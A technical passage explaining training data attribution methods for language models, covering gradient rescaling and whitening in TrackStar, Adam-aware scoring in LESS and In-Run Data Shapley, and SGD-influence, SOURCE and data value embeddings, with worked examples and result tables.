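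Rescaling before projection also reduces the random error that projection adds to a dot product. This error is proportional to the lengths of the two gradients, and a few large entries can make up much of that length. In the earlier model with 1,000 parameters, an influential example with its signal in the small parameters had an expected score of 99. Projecting the raw gradients to 100 numbers would add an error with a standard deviation of about 199. Rescaling first would lower this to about 100 and leave the expected score at 99.

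### A whitening matrix for the prompt template

With an ordinary whitening matrix, many of the top results merely resembled the form of the question. The queries followed templates such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:", and sentences with similar phrasing scored well whether or not they concerned the right college. Chang and colleagues therefore mixed in a second matrix, computed from the gradients of the queries:

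$$R = \lambda R_{\text{eval}} + (1 - \lambda) R_{\text{train}}$$

Directions that all the queries share have large values in $R_{\text{eval}}$, so whitening now shrinks them. Suppose a direction that represents the template has an average squared gradient of 1 among training texts and 100 among queries. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the mixture is 90.1, so whitening divides the direction's term in the dot product by 90.1.

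They chose $\lambda$ so that the query matrix outweighs the training matrix in roughly the 1,000 strongest of the 65,536 directions. This gave $\lambda = 0.90$ for single sentences and $\lambda = 0.99$ for web pages, which are longer and have larger gradients.

A training example's score for a query therefore depends on which other queries are in the set. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what to suppress is somewhat subjective. For example, someone studying how the model learned to answer in this format would want the template directions left in.

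### How much each correction added

The main test used 5,415 facts and searched all 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences. On average, 2.5 sentences state a given fact. The recall column gives the share of facts with at least one such sentence in the top ten results, and the tail-patch score is an average over those ten results.

| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Recall in the top ten | Tail-patch score |
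|---|---|---|---|
| Plain dot product | 0.064 | 0.114 | +0.35% |
| Unit normalization | 0.266 | 0.358 | +0.65% |
| Unit normalization and whitening | 0.290 | 0.399 | +0.85% |
| Unit normalization and rescaling | 0.300 | 0.413 | +0.71% |
| All three | 0.295 | 0.406 | +0.87% |
| TrackStar (all three, mixed matrix) | 0.365 | 0.496 | +0.90% |

After unit normalization, the mixed matrix brought the largest gain in mean reciprocal rank. Rescaling and ordinary whitening each helped a little, but using both was hardly better than using one, which makes sense if they largely correct the same imbalance. Whitening improved the tail-patch score more than rescaling did, perhaps because whitening also accounts for correlations.

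The table can't show which exponent is best, because every rescaled version divides both gradients. Chang and colleagues match the row that uses both unit normalization and rescaling to the methods of Akyürek and colleagues and of *LESS*, but *LESS* puts only the training gradient through Adam's update. Dividing only one gradient might have done better on the tail-patch score, since that score measures the effect of a single optimizer step.

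Chang and colleagues then searched C4, the web corpus they had trained the model on. The corpus has 365 million passages, and the index of stored vectors took up 87 terabytes.

| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Recall in the top ten | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled dot product | 0.003 | 0.015 | +0.04% |
| Rescaling and unit normalization | 0.252 | 0.393 | +1.95% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 0.515 | +2.11% |
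| BM25 (text search) | 0.687 | 0.845 | +0.83% |

Rescaling barely helped here without unit normalization. C4 passages can be up to 2,048 tokens long, and the rescaled dot product often returned long, irrelevant ones because their gradients were large.

TRAK did very badly on the Wikipedia sentences, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.001. The same implementation had reached 0.401 in a smaller test with only 300 wrong sentences per query. TRAK multiplies each text's score by one minus the average probability of its tokens, and applying this factor to each token separately raised the 0.001 to 0.122. The lack of unit normalization also lowered the score, and whitening was not the main cause. The drop from 0.401 to 0.001 is a reason for caution about the small candidate sets in earlier work, including that of Akyürek and colleagues, who describe their own results as upper bounds.

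### Stating a fact and teaching it

BM25 ranks texts by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight, and doesn't use the model at all. It was still much better than TrackStar at finding sentences that state the fact, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.592 on the Wikipedia sentences, compared with 0.365 for TrackStar.

The tail-patch scores reverse this order. One training step on a TrackStar result raised the probability of the right answer by 0.90 percentage points on average, compared with 0.41 for a BM25 result and 0.52 for a sentence known to state the fact. On C4, TrackStar's score was about 2.5 times BM25's. The tail-patch score favors gradient methods, which may explain part of this advantage.

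A retraining experiment in *TRAK* avoids that problem. It used 50 facts that a smaller version of mT5 had learned during fine-tuning. Park and colleagues removed the top 500 examples for each fact, about 18,000 in total, and fine-tuned the model again. Accuracy on the 50 facts fell by 34% with TRAK's examples removed and by 10% with BM25's. Removing every example labelled as stating one of the facts lowered accuracy by only 12%, although this removed fewer examples, about 10,800. On the usual retrieval measure, TRAK had scored 0.42 and BM25 0.77.

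A model can evidently learn a fact from texts that don't state it. It might combine two other facts or pick up a pattern. For example, a sentence saying that people from Bulgaria are Bulgarian could help it work out what to call people from Korea. TrackStar's results contain many such cases. For the query "Disneyland is named after", the top result was a page about Gerlaw City, which is named after Robert Gerlaw. For a query about Alemayehu Shumye, an Ethiopian who died in Addis Ababa, the top result was the biography of another Alemayehu. For C4, 62% of the top results at least partly matched the name of the answer.

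Some results are wrong. The top result for the city where Cadillac was founded was a page about a comics podcast. When the model wrongly answered that the word "Présent" is English, one of the top results was a page that repeats "Sorry, this entry is only available in English". Chang and colleagues suspect that many weakly relevant repetitions add up to a high score. None of the corrections prevents this, because repeating a sentence makes the whole gradient point more strongly in that sentence's direction.

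The labels can also make text search look better than it is. Akyürek and colleagues built a second test from invented facts about numbered entities, which the model could not have known beforehand, and used several spellings of each name to reduce word overlap. On this test, TracIn's mean reciprocal rank was 100 out of 100, while BM25's was 87.7. On the real facts, BM25 had led 77.6 to 62.4.

### Rarely active parameters and damping

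Rescaling amplifies parameters that are almost always inactive, because it divides their gradients by a very small typical size. Suppose a parameter has a gradient of 1 in one example out of a million and zero in all the others. Its second moment is then $10^{-6}$, so its typical size is $10^{-3}$. If a training example and a query both activate it, its term in the score is 1 with raw gradients, 1,000 after dividing one gradient and 1,000,000 after dividing both. In a model with 8 billion other parameters, all uncorrelated and rescaled to a typical size of 1, the rest of the score would have a standard deviation of only about 89,000, so the one rare parameter they share would determine the ranking.

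Sometimes that is the desired result. If the parameter responds to an unusual surname, two texts that share it probably do belong together. BM25 gives rare words extra weight for the same reason. But if the parameter responds to a formatting error, rescaling will put a badly formatted page at the top of the ranking.

The second-moment estimate can also be far too low. At Adam's default setting, the running average keeps 99.9% of its value at each step. After 10,000 steps without a gradient, it shrinks to about 0.005% of what it was, and the next example to activate the parameter gets a very large rescaled gradient. The $10^{-8}$ that Adam adds to the denominator as a safeguard is too small to help much.

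The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant $\delta$ to every second moment before dividing. With $\delta = 10^{-4}$, the rare parameter's term falls from 1,000,000 to about 9,900, while the term for a parameter with a second moment of 1 barely changes. A larger $\delta$ keeps more parameters with small second moments from inflating the score, but it also corrects less for large gradients. Once $\delta$ far exceeds every second moment, all parameters have nearly the same divisor, and the ranking returns to that of the plain dot product.

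Whitening has the same weakness in directions where gradients are rarely large, and it fails if there are fewer examples than dimensions, because $R$ then has no inverse. Adding a constant to the diagonal of $R$ solves both problems. TrackStar's mixture has a similar effect. Chang and colleagues found that the query matrix alone would excessively amplify directions that are rare among the queries. If a direction has an average squared gradient of 0.0001 among queries and 1 among training texts, the query matrix alone would multiply its term by 10,000, whereas the mixture with $\lambda = 0.9$ would multiply it by about 10.

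A smaller projection may also act as a kind of damping. On CIFAR-2, TRAK's linear datamodeling score rose and then fell as the number of projected dimensions increased, and Park and colleagues suggest that compression has a regularizing effect. Chang and colleagues found that attribution for their 8-billion-parameter model was still improving at 65,536 dimensions, where they stopped because they ran out of memory.

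## Scoring the step that Adam takes

Dividing gradients by their typical size accounts for only part of what Adam does. Each Adam step also includes momentum from earlier batches, and the divisor changes with the current batch. A formula derived for SGD leaves out both effects, so its scores can be wrong even for a single step.

Training with SGD would remove the mismatch, but the model would probably be worse. When Xia and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on a random quarter of their data, its average score on three benchmarks was 46.9 with Adam and 44.0 with SGD.

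### What goes into one step

Take a single parameter. Let $m$ and $v$ be Adam's running averages of its gradient and squared gradient just before the step, and let $G$ be the average gradient of the $b$ examples in the current batch. With Adam's default settings, and late enough in training that the corrections for starting at zero no longer matter, the parameter changes by

$$\Delta w = -\frac{\alpha}{D}\Big(0.9\,m + \frac{0.1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} g(z_i)\Big), \qquad D = \sqrt{0.999\,v + 0.001\,G^2}$$

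leaving out the tiny $\epsilon$. Suppose $m = 0.5$, $v = 1$, and the batch contains two examples with gradients of 3 and 1. Momentum adds 0.45 to the sum in brackets, the first example adds 0.15 and the second adds 0.05. Under SGD, the two examples would cause 75% and 25% of the step. Under Adam they cause 23% and 8%, and momentum causes the other 69%. If $m$ were $-0.5$, the parameter would even move in the opposite direction from the one that lowers the current batch's loss.

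The divisor $D$ is harder to split among examples because it contains the square of the whole batch's gradient. With two examples, $G^2$ is $(g_1^2 + 2g_1g_2 + g_2^2)/4$, and the middle term depends on both. Deng and colleagues identify this as an obstacle to extending SGD's attribution formulas to AdamW, because removing an example no longer subtracts a fixed amount from the step.

The effect is clearest at the first step, where the corrected averages are $G$ and $G^2$, so every parameter moves by $\alpha$ and only the sign of $G$ matters. If two examples have gradients 3 and 1, removing either one leaves the step unchanged, although together they caused all of it. If the gradients are 3 and $-1$, removing the first example reverses the step and removing the second changes nothing.

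Later in training, the current batch usually has little effect on $D$. With $v = 1$, a batch gradient of 10 raises $D$ by 5%. The exception is a parameter that has been inactive for so long that $v$ is close to zero. If $m$ is also close to zero, the parameter moves by about $3.2\alpha$ however large the new gradient is, so the examples that activated it share a step of fixed size.

### LESS and the Adam direction

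*LESS*, Xia and colleagues' data-selection method, scores a training example by the step that Adam would take if that example were the whole batch. Leaving out the corrections for starting at zero, the direction of this step is

$$\Gamma(z) = \frac{\beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g(z)}{\sqrt{\beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g(z)^2}+\epsilon}$$

with every operation applied to each parameter separately. The score is the cosine similarity between $\Gamma(z)$ and the query's plain gradient, summed over checkpoints and weighted by the learning rate. Since only the training gradient goes through Adam's rule, this amounts to dividing once by the gradient scale. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) describes LESS as a first-order approximation of Adam's training dynamics. Strictly, that is true only of the dot product with $\Gamma(z)$, because a cosine no longer estimates a change in loss.

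For SGD, Xia and colleagues show that a batch's effect is the sum of its examples' effects. They write that an analogous formula follows "straightforwardly" for Adam, but it does only if the divisor stays fixed. Treating one example as a whole batch also exaggerates its effect on the divisor, because averaging makes batch gradients much smaller than individual ones. With batches of 128 unrelated examples, the size that LESS used, a gradient entry five times its usual size would roughly double its divisor in $\Gamma(z)$ but barely change the divisor in the actual batch.

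The momentum term also makes the score depend on gradient length again, even after unit normalization. The term is the same for every candidate, so it changes the direction of short gradients most. Suppose the momentum is $(1, 0)$, both divisors are 1 and the query's gradient is $(0, 1)$. Training gradients of $(0, 1)$ and $(0, 10)$ both have a cosine of 1 with the query, but their Adam directions are $(0.9, 0.1)$ and $(0.9, 1)$, whose cosines with the query are 0.11 and 0.74. The effect may be modest in practice. With batches of 128 unrelated examples, the momentum term would be only about a fifth as large as a typical example's own term, though it would be larger if the gradients tend to agree.

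LESS is also circular, because $m$ and $v$ depend on the training data, which LESS is supposed to choose. Xia and colleagues get around this with a warm-up run of four epochs on a random 5% of the data. They save the model and the running averages after each epoch, then compute $\Gamma(z)$ for all 270,000 candidates. This took 48 hours on one A100 GPU, even though they trained only 135 million parameters added to a 7-billion-parameter model. The compressed results took up 17.7 gigabytes, and choosing data for a new task then took less than a minute.

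To see whether the Adam direction was worth the trouble, they compared it with the plain gradient and with the gradient's signs alone, which approximate Adam's steps early in training. For this test the warm-up run used all the data:

| Examples chosen by | MMLU | TyDiQA | BBH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam direction | 51.6 | 57.9 | 41.9 | 50.5 |
| Plain gradient | 50.9 | 58.1 | 40.0 | 49.7 |
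| Signs only | 49.7 | 54.8 | 39.0 | 47.8 |
| Random selection | 46.5 | 52.7 | 38.9 | 46.0 |

*OptiSelect* (2026), a paper on choosing data before each update, cites LESS as finding that Adam-aware selection is consistently better. However, the plain gradient did slightly better on TyDiQA, and on average it achieved more than four fifths of the Adam direction's gain over random selection. Using only signs did worse than using the plain gradient, perhaps because an entry at a hundredth of its usual size then counts as much as one at its full size.

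### Shapley values for one SGD step

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is game theory's standard way to divide a joint result when the members' contributions don't simply add up. It averages what each member adds over all the orders in which the group could assemble. If two examples have gradients of 3 and 1 at Adam's first step, whichever is added first causes the whole movement and the other adds nothing, so each gets half the credit.

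Computing Shapley values for a whole training set means retraining the model on an enormous number of subsets. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) avoids the retraining by treating each training step as a separate game. The players are the examples in the batch, and the result for a subset is how much the query's loss would have fallen if the step had used only that subset. An example's score, called its In-Run Data Shapley value, is the sum of its Shapley values over the steps that used it.

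Under SGD, and with the first-order approximation, each example adds $\eta_t\, g_t(z) \cdot g_t(z')$ whichever others are present. Its Shapley value is therefore exactly TracIn's term for that step. A second-order approximation also includes interactions between examples. With SGD's step written as a sum over the batch, and with positive scores for proponents, it gives

$$\eta_t\, g_t(z) \cdot g_t(z') \;-\; \frac{\eta_t^2}{2}\, g_t(z)^\top H'_t \sum_{z_i \in B_t} g_t(z_i)$$

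where $H'_t$ is the Hessian of the query's loss. In the worked example from the first section, TracIn predicted a loss reduction of 0.2 and the true value was 0.195. The second-order formula gives exactly 0.195. If the batch contains two copies of the training example, each copy gets 0.19, and their sum of 0.38 is again the true reduction. TracIn would give them 0.2 each. On GPT-2, the first-order approximation was generally within 10% of the true change at a step, and the second-order one was within 4%.

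A shortcut called the ghost dot-product makes the calculation fast. In any linear layer, including the output layer, the dot product of two examples' gradients equals the product $(a \cdot a')\,(\delta \cdot \delta')$, where $a$ is the layer's input for one example, $\delta$ is the error signal at its output, and $a'$ and $\delta'$ are the same quantities for the other example. Ordinary training already computes $a$ and $\delta$ for every example. If the query joins the batch for this calculation, one backward pass (the computation that produces the gradients) yields all the dot products without forming a separate gradient for each example. For text, the formula sums over pairs of token positions. First-order scores added almost nothing to the training time of GPT-2, and second-order scores about doubled it. However, the query must be available before training begins, unless one uses checkpoints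 instead.

The shortcut relies on SGD's linear update, so the researchers used SGD scores in place of Adam scores. The SGD scores were still useful for filtering training data. About 16% of the texts in a 10-billion-token sample of the Pile, a standard text collection, had negative second-order scores, and a new GPT-2 trained without those texts reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps.

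### Extending the method to Adam

*In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method by treating the running averages from before each step as fixed. The score at a step is the dot product of the query's gradient with the Adam step that the training example would cause on its own. This resembles LESS, but uses a dot product instead of a cosine and covers every step of the actual run instead of a few checkpoints.

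The remaining difficulty is that the example's own squared gradient appears in the divisor. Ding and colleagues approximate the divisor's effect by a straight line around its previous value $A$:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon} \approx \frac{1}{A} - \frac{c\, g(z)^2}{2A^3}$$

where $c$ is the weight of the newest squared gradient. Multiplying this by the numerator, which contains momentum and the example's gradient, produces four terms. They drop the two that contain a square or a cube of the gradient, which leaves

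$$\text{score}_t(z, z') \approx \eta_t \sum_j \frac{g_j(z')}{A_j}\,\big(c_1 m_j + c_2\, g_j(z)\big)$$

Late in training, $c_1$ is about 0.9 and $c_2$ is about 0.1. The correction for the current gradient's effect on the divisor has disappeared again, so apart from the momentum term, the score is the plain dot product with one of the two gradients divided by its typical size.

Because each weight now has its own divisor, the dot product no longer splits into two simple factors. But applying the divisors to the query's gradient instead gives the same result. If $Q$ is the query's gradient for one layer with every entry divided by $A$, the example's own term in that layer is proportional to $\delta^\top Q\, a$, which again requires no separate gradient for the training example. On GPT-2 Small, training with scores ran at 95% of normal speed and used almost no extra memory. Computing a separate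 Adam step for each example ran at 28% of normal speed and used two and a half times the memory.

The momentum term is questionable as attribution. Momentum would move the parameters even if the batch were empty, so none of the batch's examples caused that part of the step, yet the formula adds it to all their scores. Every example in a batch gets the same amount, so the ranking within the batch doesn't change. But the term can change rankings across batches, because an example scores higher if it happened to come up at a step where momentum reduced the query's loss.

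### How well the Adam scores agree with measurements

Ding and colleagues report several correlations, which answer different questions:

| Comparison | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|
| Shapley values from retraining, SGD against Adam | 0.06 |
| In-run scores from separate SGD and Adam runs | 0.11 |
| SGD formula against measured one-step effects in an Adam run | 0.84 |
| Adam formula against the same effects | 0.999 |
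| Fast Adam formula against the full one | 0.98 |
| The same, in the first ten steps | 0.75 |

The paper's abstract presents 0.11 as the agreement between SGD-based scores and true contributions under Adam, but the experiment behind it compares two independent runs. Two Adam runs with different batch orders might not agree very well either, and Ding and colleagues give no such comparison. The figure of 0.84 isolates the choice of formula better. (The paper's introduction gives it as 0.74.)

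The correlation of 0.999 is for the loss change right after one explicit Adam step. It confirms that the first-order approximation is accurate over this short distance. The correlation stayed above 0.96 for learning rates from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-3}$. The fast formula is least reliable at the start of training, when $v$ has little history and the current gradient changes the divisor most.

For a practical test, they fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify 5,000 snippets of film reviews as positive or negative. They removed the lowest-scoring examples, random examples or the highest-scoring ones, and retrained. The table shows accuracy, averaged over three seeds:

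| Share removed | Adam: lowest | Adam: random | Adam: highest | SGD: lowest | SGD: random | SGD: highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 85.6% | 83.9% | 81.3% | 81.2% |
| 20% | 87.2% | 86.8% | 86.1% | 82.3% | 77.1% | 76.5% |
| 30% | 86.8% | 86.0% | 85.0% | 71.2% | 67.6% | 63.8% |

The Adam scores contain information, since removing low-scoring examples was always better than removing random ones, but at 20% removal the advantage was only about three of the 872 validation examples. The table doesn't support Ding and colleagues' conclusion that SGD scores are a poor guide for models trained with Adam, because in the SGD columns, SGD both produced the scores and trained the final model. The advantage over random removal was also larger in those columns at every removal level. Testing the conclusion would require removing examples by their SGD scores and then training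 with AdamW.

Their other experiment gives the Adam version a much bigger lead. They altered a training sentence, used it as a query, and checked where the original ranked among about 1,000 training texts. For a paraphrase, the original's average rank was 6.6 with the Adam scores and 150 with the SGD scores. For a lightly edited or shortened copy, the ranks were 3.4 and 166. These results are hard to reconcile with *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, where the SGD formula ranked the original first out of about 320,000 texts for both partial copies and paraphrases. The models and data differ, but an unusually weak SGD baseline may explain part of the gap.

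### Capturing Adam steps with dattri-LLM

Computing an example's exact Adam direction requires $m$ and $v$ from the step that used the example, and the next update overwrites them. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, present a software library that applies Adam's rule while training is still running, without changes to the training code. For each layer it does the following:

1. Record the inputs $a$ and error signals $\delta$ during the ordinary backward pass.
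2. Choose a fixed random subset of the weights, called a mask, and compute each example's gradient for those weights only. The entry for the weight from input $c$ to output $r$ is the sum of $\delta_r a_c$ over the token positions.
3. Read $m$ and $v$ for the same weights from the optimizer and compute $\Gamma(z)$.
4. Store the result and discard the raw gradient.

The library uses a mask because Adam's rule requires each weight's own gradient, and random projection mixes the weights together. LESS also applies the rule before projecting, but to every trainable parameter. Users can switch the rule off for the query to reproduce LESS's comparison between an Adam direction and a plain gradient. Both the library and LESS apply the rule to each example as if it were the whole batch.

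Liu and colleagues say Adam's rule needs about the same resources as projecting gradients during capture, but they don't time it separately. They do time AdamW-influence, which follows each example's effect through later steps. On GPT-2, scoring 64 queries this way took 28 seconds and 8 gigabytes of GPU memory with ten masks of 8,192 weights per layer, compared with 1,137 seconds and 25 gigabytes with all the weights. The rank correlation with single-run leave-one-out effects was 0.76 with the masks and 0.85 without them. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using all the weights exceeded the memory of a 183-gigabyte GPU.

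Liu and colleagues used the plain dot product to choose data during training, even though AdamW performed the updates. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on general instructions and measured how well it predicted summaries of conversations. At each step they discarded the lowest-scoring half of the batch, ranking examples separately in each layer. The model's final perplexity was 5.11 instead of 6.31 (lower is better), and each step took 146 milliseconds instead of 89. They didn't try the Adam direction in this experiment, so it doesn't show whether the correction would have helped further.

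### What happens after the step

LESS and In-Run Data Shapley measure an example's effect only at the step that uses it, but with Adam's default settings only a tenth of the example's gradient reaches the parameters at that step. Another 9% follows at the next step through momentum, and it takes 22 steps for 90% to arrive. If the query's gradient and Adam's divisors hardly change over those steps, all the scores are too small by the same factor and the ranking is still right. This doesn't apply to an example in the last batch of the run, because the rest of its gradient never reaches the parameters. An example's squared gradient also stays in the divisors, where it slightly shrinks each parameter's steps for around a thousand updates.

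Neither method accounts for how a changed model responds to later batches. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that LESS gives two identical examples the same high score, as though the second would improve the model as much as the first. The second-order SGD formula accounts for duplicates in the same batch, but not for a copy that arrives a hundred steps later. If the later copy would have had the same effect on the model, removing the first may barely change the final prediction, however high its score.

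## Following an example's effect through later training steps

Removing a training example from one step of a run slightly changes the parameters that every later step starts from. TracIn does not account for this, and the resulting error can be large.

Suppose training consists of two SGD steps with a step size of 0.1, both on the example from the first section with inputs $(1, 2)$ and target 3. The first step lowers the query's loss from 2 to 0.5, and the second lowers it from 0.5 to 0.125. TracIn's idealized score therefore gives 1.5 to the first copy and 0.375 to the second. But if we remove the first copy and replay the run, the second copy lowers the loss from 2 to 0.5. Removing either copy therefore raises the final loss by 0.375, which is only a quarter of the first copy's score.

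The two removal effects add up to 0.75, but training lowered the loss by 1.875. A score that predicts the effects of removal therefore can't also split the total loss reduction among the examples, which is what TracIn's idealized score does.

### The missing factor

Let $w_t$ be the parameters in the recorded run, $w'_t$ the parameters in a run that leaves out example $z$ at step $s$, and $d_t = w'_t - w_t$ the difference. Before step $s$ the two runs are identical. At step $s$ only the recorded run takes $z$'s share of the step, so

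$$d_{s+1} = \frac{\eta_s}{b}\, g_s(z)$$

From then on both runs use the same batches, but each computes its gradients at its own parameters. If $L_t$ is the average loss of the batch at step $t$ and $H_t$ is its Hessian, then

$$d_{t+1} = d_t - \eta_t\big[\nabla L_t(w'_t) - \nabla L_t(w_t)\big] \approx (I - \eta_t H_t)\, d_t$$

The approximation assumes that the gradient changes linearly over the small distance between the two runs. Applying it at every remaining step, and then treating the query's loss as a straight line too, gives

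$$\ell(w'_T, z') - \ell(w_T, z') \approx \frac{\eta_s}{b}\, g_T(z')^\top \big[(I - \eta_{T-1}H_{T-1}) \cdots (I - \eta_{s+1}H_{s+1})\big]\, g_s(z)$$

Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019) derived this estimate, which later papers call SGD-influence, in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*. Unlike TracIn's term for the same step, SGD-influence includes the product in square brackets and takes the query's gradient at the end of training instead of at step $s$.

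With the two copies, the product has one factor. The Hessian at the second step has a curvature of 5 in the direction of the first copy's gradient, so the factor is $1 - 0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$ and the second step halves the shift. The formula predicts that removing the first copy will raise the loss by 0.25. The true increase is 0.375, and the prediction is too low because the shift is too large for a straight line to describe the query's loss well. It is still much closer than TracIn's value of 2.

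### Why steep directions forget

In a direction with curvature $\kappa$, each later SGD step multiplies the difference between the runs by $1 - \eta\kappa$. If $\eta\kappa$ is 0.1, then $0.9^{50}$ of the difference, or about 0.5%, remains after 50 steps. If $\eta\kappa$ is 0.001, about 95% remains. When curvature is high, a small shift in the parameters noticeably changes the gradients of later examples, which pushes the parameters back toward where they would have been. When curvature is low, the later gradients hardly change, so most of the shift remains.

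Gradients also tend to be large in steep directions, so TracIn gives these directions the most weight. For example, two parameters might have curvatures of 10 and 0.1 and be trained with a step size of 0.01. If the model fits its data well, a parameter's curvature roughly equals the second moment of its gradient, as explained in the section on rescaling, so typical gradients for the two parameters have sizes of about 3.2 and 0.32. If a training example and a query both have gradients of these sizes with matching signs, the parameters contribute 10 and 0.1 to the dot product. After 50 more steps, the remaining effects are proportional to 0.05 and 0.095. The first parameter therefore supplies 99% of the TracIn score but only about a third of the remaining effect.

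The error depends on when the run used the example. If the example was in the last batch, no later steps can change its effect, so the product drops out and TracIn's score is nearly right. An identical gradient from early in training gets the same score at the same learning rate, even though later steps may have removed most of its effect in steep directions.

Later steps can also amplify a difference. Where the loss curves downward, $\kappa$ is negative and $1 - \eta\kappa$ is greater than 1. With $\eta\kappa = -0.01$, the difference grows by a factor of 2.7 over 100 steps. Where the curvature is so high that $\eta\kappa$ exceeds 2, the difference also grows and switches sign at each step.

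### Repeated visits lead to the influence function

Suppose a run uses the same example at $K$ consecutive steps and its gradient stays about the same. Each visit adds a shift of the same size, but the older shifts have already shrunk. In a direction with curvature $\kappa$, the total is the gradient times

$$\eta \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} (1-\eta\kappa)^k = \frac{1 - (1-\eta\kappa)^K}{\kappa}$$

which approaches $1/\kappa$ as $K$ grows. This is the inverse-Hessian weight of the influence function. For the two parameters above, 50 visits at a step size of 0.01 give these weights:

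| Method | Curvature 10 | Curvature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient tracing ($\eta K$) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Following the later steps | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| Influence function ($1/\kappa$) | 0.10 | 10 |

Gradient tracing's estimate is almost right in the flat direction but five times too high in the steep one. The influence function's estimate is right in the steep direction but about twenty times too high in the flat one, because it assumes that training continued until the example reached its full effect there.

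Wang and colleagues proved a version of this result for an example that is equally likely to enter the run at any step. Its average effect approaches the influence function as the run gets longer, if the learning rate is constant and every checkpoint and Hessian is close to the final one. These conditions almost never hold in real training, and Wang and colleagues regard the result as a reason not to use influence functions for a particular run.

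A small change to the influence function makes it roughly right in both directions. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* points out that the weight in the formula above behaves much like $1/(\kappa + \delta)$ with $\delta = 1/(\eta K)$. In the example, $\delta$ is 2, which gives weights of 0.08 and 0.48. This is ordinary damping, except that the learning rate and the number of steps set the constant, which researchers usually have to choose by hand.

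### Computing SGD-influence

The product of Hessians looks impossible to compute for a large network, but Hara and colleagues never form a Hessian. During training they save the parameters, the batch and the learning rate at every step. They then work backwards with a single vector $u$, which starts as the query's gradient at the final parameters:

1. At step $t$, add $\frac{\eta_t}{b}\, u \cdot g_t(z)$ to the score of every example $z$ in that step's batch.
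2. Replace $u$ with $u - \eta_t H_t u$.
3. Go back to the previous step and repeat.

Software can compute $H_t u$ directly by differentiating the dot product of $u$ with the batch's gradient. If an example appears in several epochs, its score is the sum of the scores from each appearance.

One test of SGD-influence used random sets of 200 training examples, removing each example in turn and replaying the run. For logistic regression on three datasets, the rank agreement between estimated and actual effects (Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings) was 0.93 to 0.95 for SGD-influence and 0.70 to 0.85 for influence functions. For a network with two layers of eight units, SGD-influence scored 0.75 on tabular data, 0.45 on documents and 0.45 on images, while influence functions scored 0.54, 0.37 and 0.27. The linear approximation therefore lost much of the ranking even in a tiny network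 trained for ten epochs.

The theory allows the error in the estimated effect to grow quickly over training. Hara and colleagues' error bound for networks grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps. Wang and colleagues later derived a bound that doesn't grow with the length of training, but they had to assume that the curvature falls steadily during the run and that longer runs use lower learning rates.

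Storage and computation are a bigger obstacle. For a model with a billion parameters, saving all of them at each of 10,000 steps would take about 40 terabytes, and every new query would require another pass through the whole run. To reduce this, Hara and colleagues also tried retracing only the last epoch. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, removing the 10 to 100 most harmful images, as identified by either the full or the last-epoch version, significantly lowered the test error. However, in the main experiment they removed the images only from the last of 20 epochs, so skipping the first 19 could not hurt the last-epoch version's results.

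### SOURCE

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* introduced a cheaper method, SOURCE, which divides training into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as statistically constant within each one. The experiments used three segments and six checkpoints. If a segment has $K$ steps and an average learning rate of $\eta$, then in a direction with curvature $\kappa$ SOURCE does two things:

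- It multiplies the example's average gradient in the segment by $(1 - e^{-\eta K \kappa})/\kappa$, which is the formula for repeated visits with an exponential in place of the power.
- It multiplies whatever effect the example had in earlier segments by $e^{-\eta K \kappa}$, to account for forgetting.

The effect at the end of training is the sum over segments. With a single segment, SOURCE is approximately the damped influence function.

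SOURCE finds the directions and their curvatures with EK-FAC, a layer-by-layer approximation of the Hessian. The whole calculation takes about as much compute as one influence-function calculation per checkpoint, so about six times as much as a single one in these experiments. Using SOURCE doesn't require knowing at which step the run used an example, because the method estimates an average over possible batch orders. As a result, unlike SGD-influence, it can't distinguish between two copies of an example in the same segment.

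In tests of regression, image classification, text classification and language modeling, SOURCE had higher linear datamodeling scores than TracIn, TRAK and influence functions when each used a single training run. When each averaged over ten runs, SOURCE was still best on every task except CIFAR-10. A comparison on small images of clothing, which also included HYDRA, showed that an accurate Hessian matters. HYDRA is an earlier method that sets all the later Hessians to zero, which removes the product from SGD-influence.

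One experiment closely matches the table of weights above. The researchers corrupted 30% of the training labels or targets and stopped training after only three epochs. Influence functions, which had beaten TracIn on fully trained models, now did worse than TracIn, as expected if they give too much weight to flat directions in which the model has barely moved. SOURCE did best. It also did well at identifying which images from a first training stage still affected a model's predictions after a second stage on another set of images.

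### One stored vector per example

Hara and colleagues' backward pass starts from a query, so each new query requires another pass. Wang and colleagues instead compute the part of the formula that doesn't depend on the query and store it for each training example. They call the result a data value embedding:

$$E_s(z) = \eta_s \big[(I - \eta_{T-1}H_{T-1}) \cdots (I - \eta_{s+1}H_{s+1})\big]\, g_s(z)$$

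This follows their convention of summing the losses in a batch instead of averaging them. The score for any query is then the dot product of $E_s(z)$ with the query's gradient at the end of training.

To avoid computing Hessians, they replace $H_t$ with the sum of $g_t(y)\, g_t(y)^\top$ over the examples $y$ in the batch. The definition then becomes a rule that starts at the last step and works backwards:

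$$E_s(z) = \eta_s\, g_s(z) - \eta_s \sum_{t > s}\, \sum_{y \in B_t} \big(g_t(y) \cdot g_s(z)\big)\, E_t(y)$$

Each later example reduces $z$'s effect if the two have similar gradients. Wang and colleagues give the example of an early text about quantum computing, which loses influence if many similar texts follow and keeps its influence if few do.

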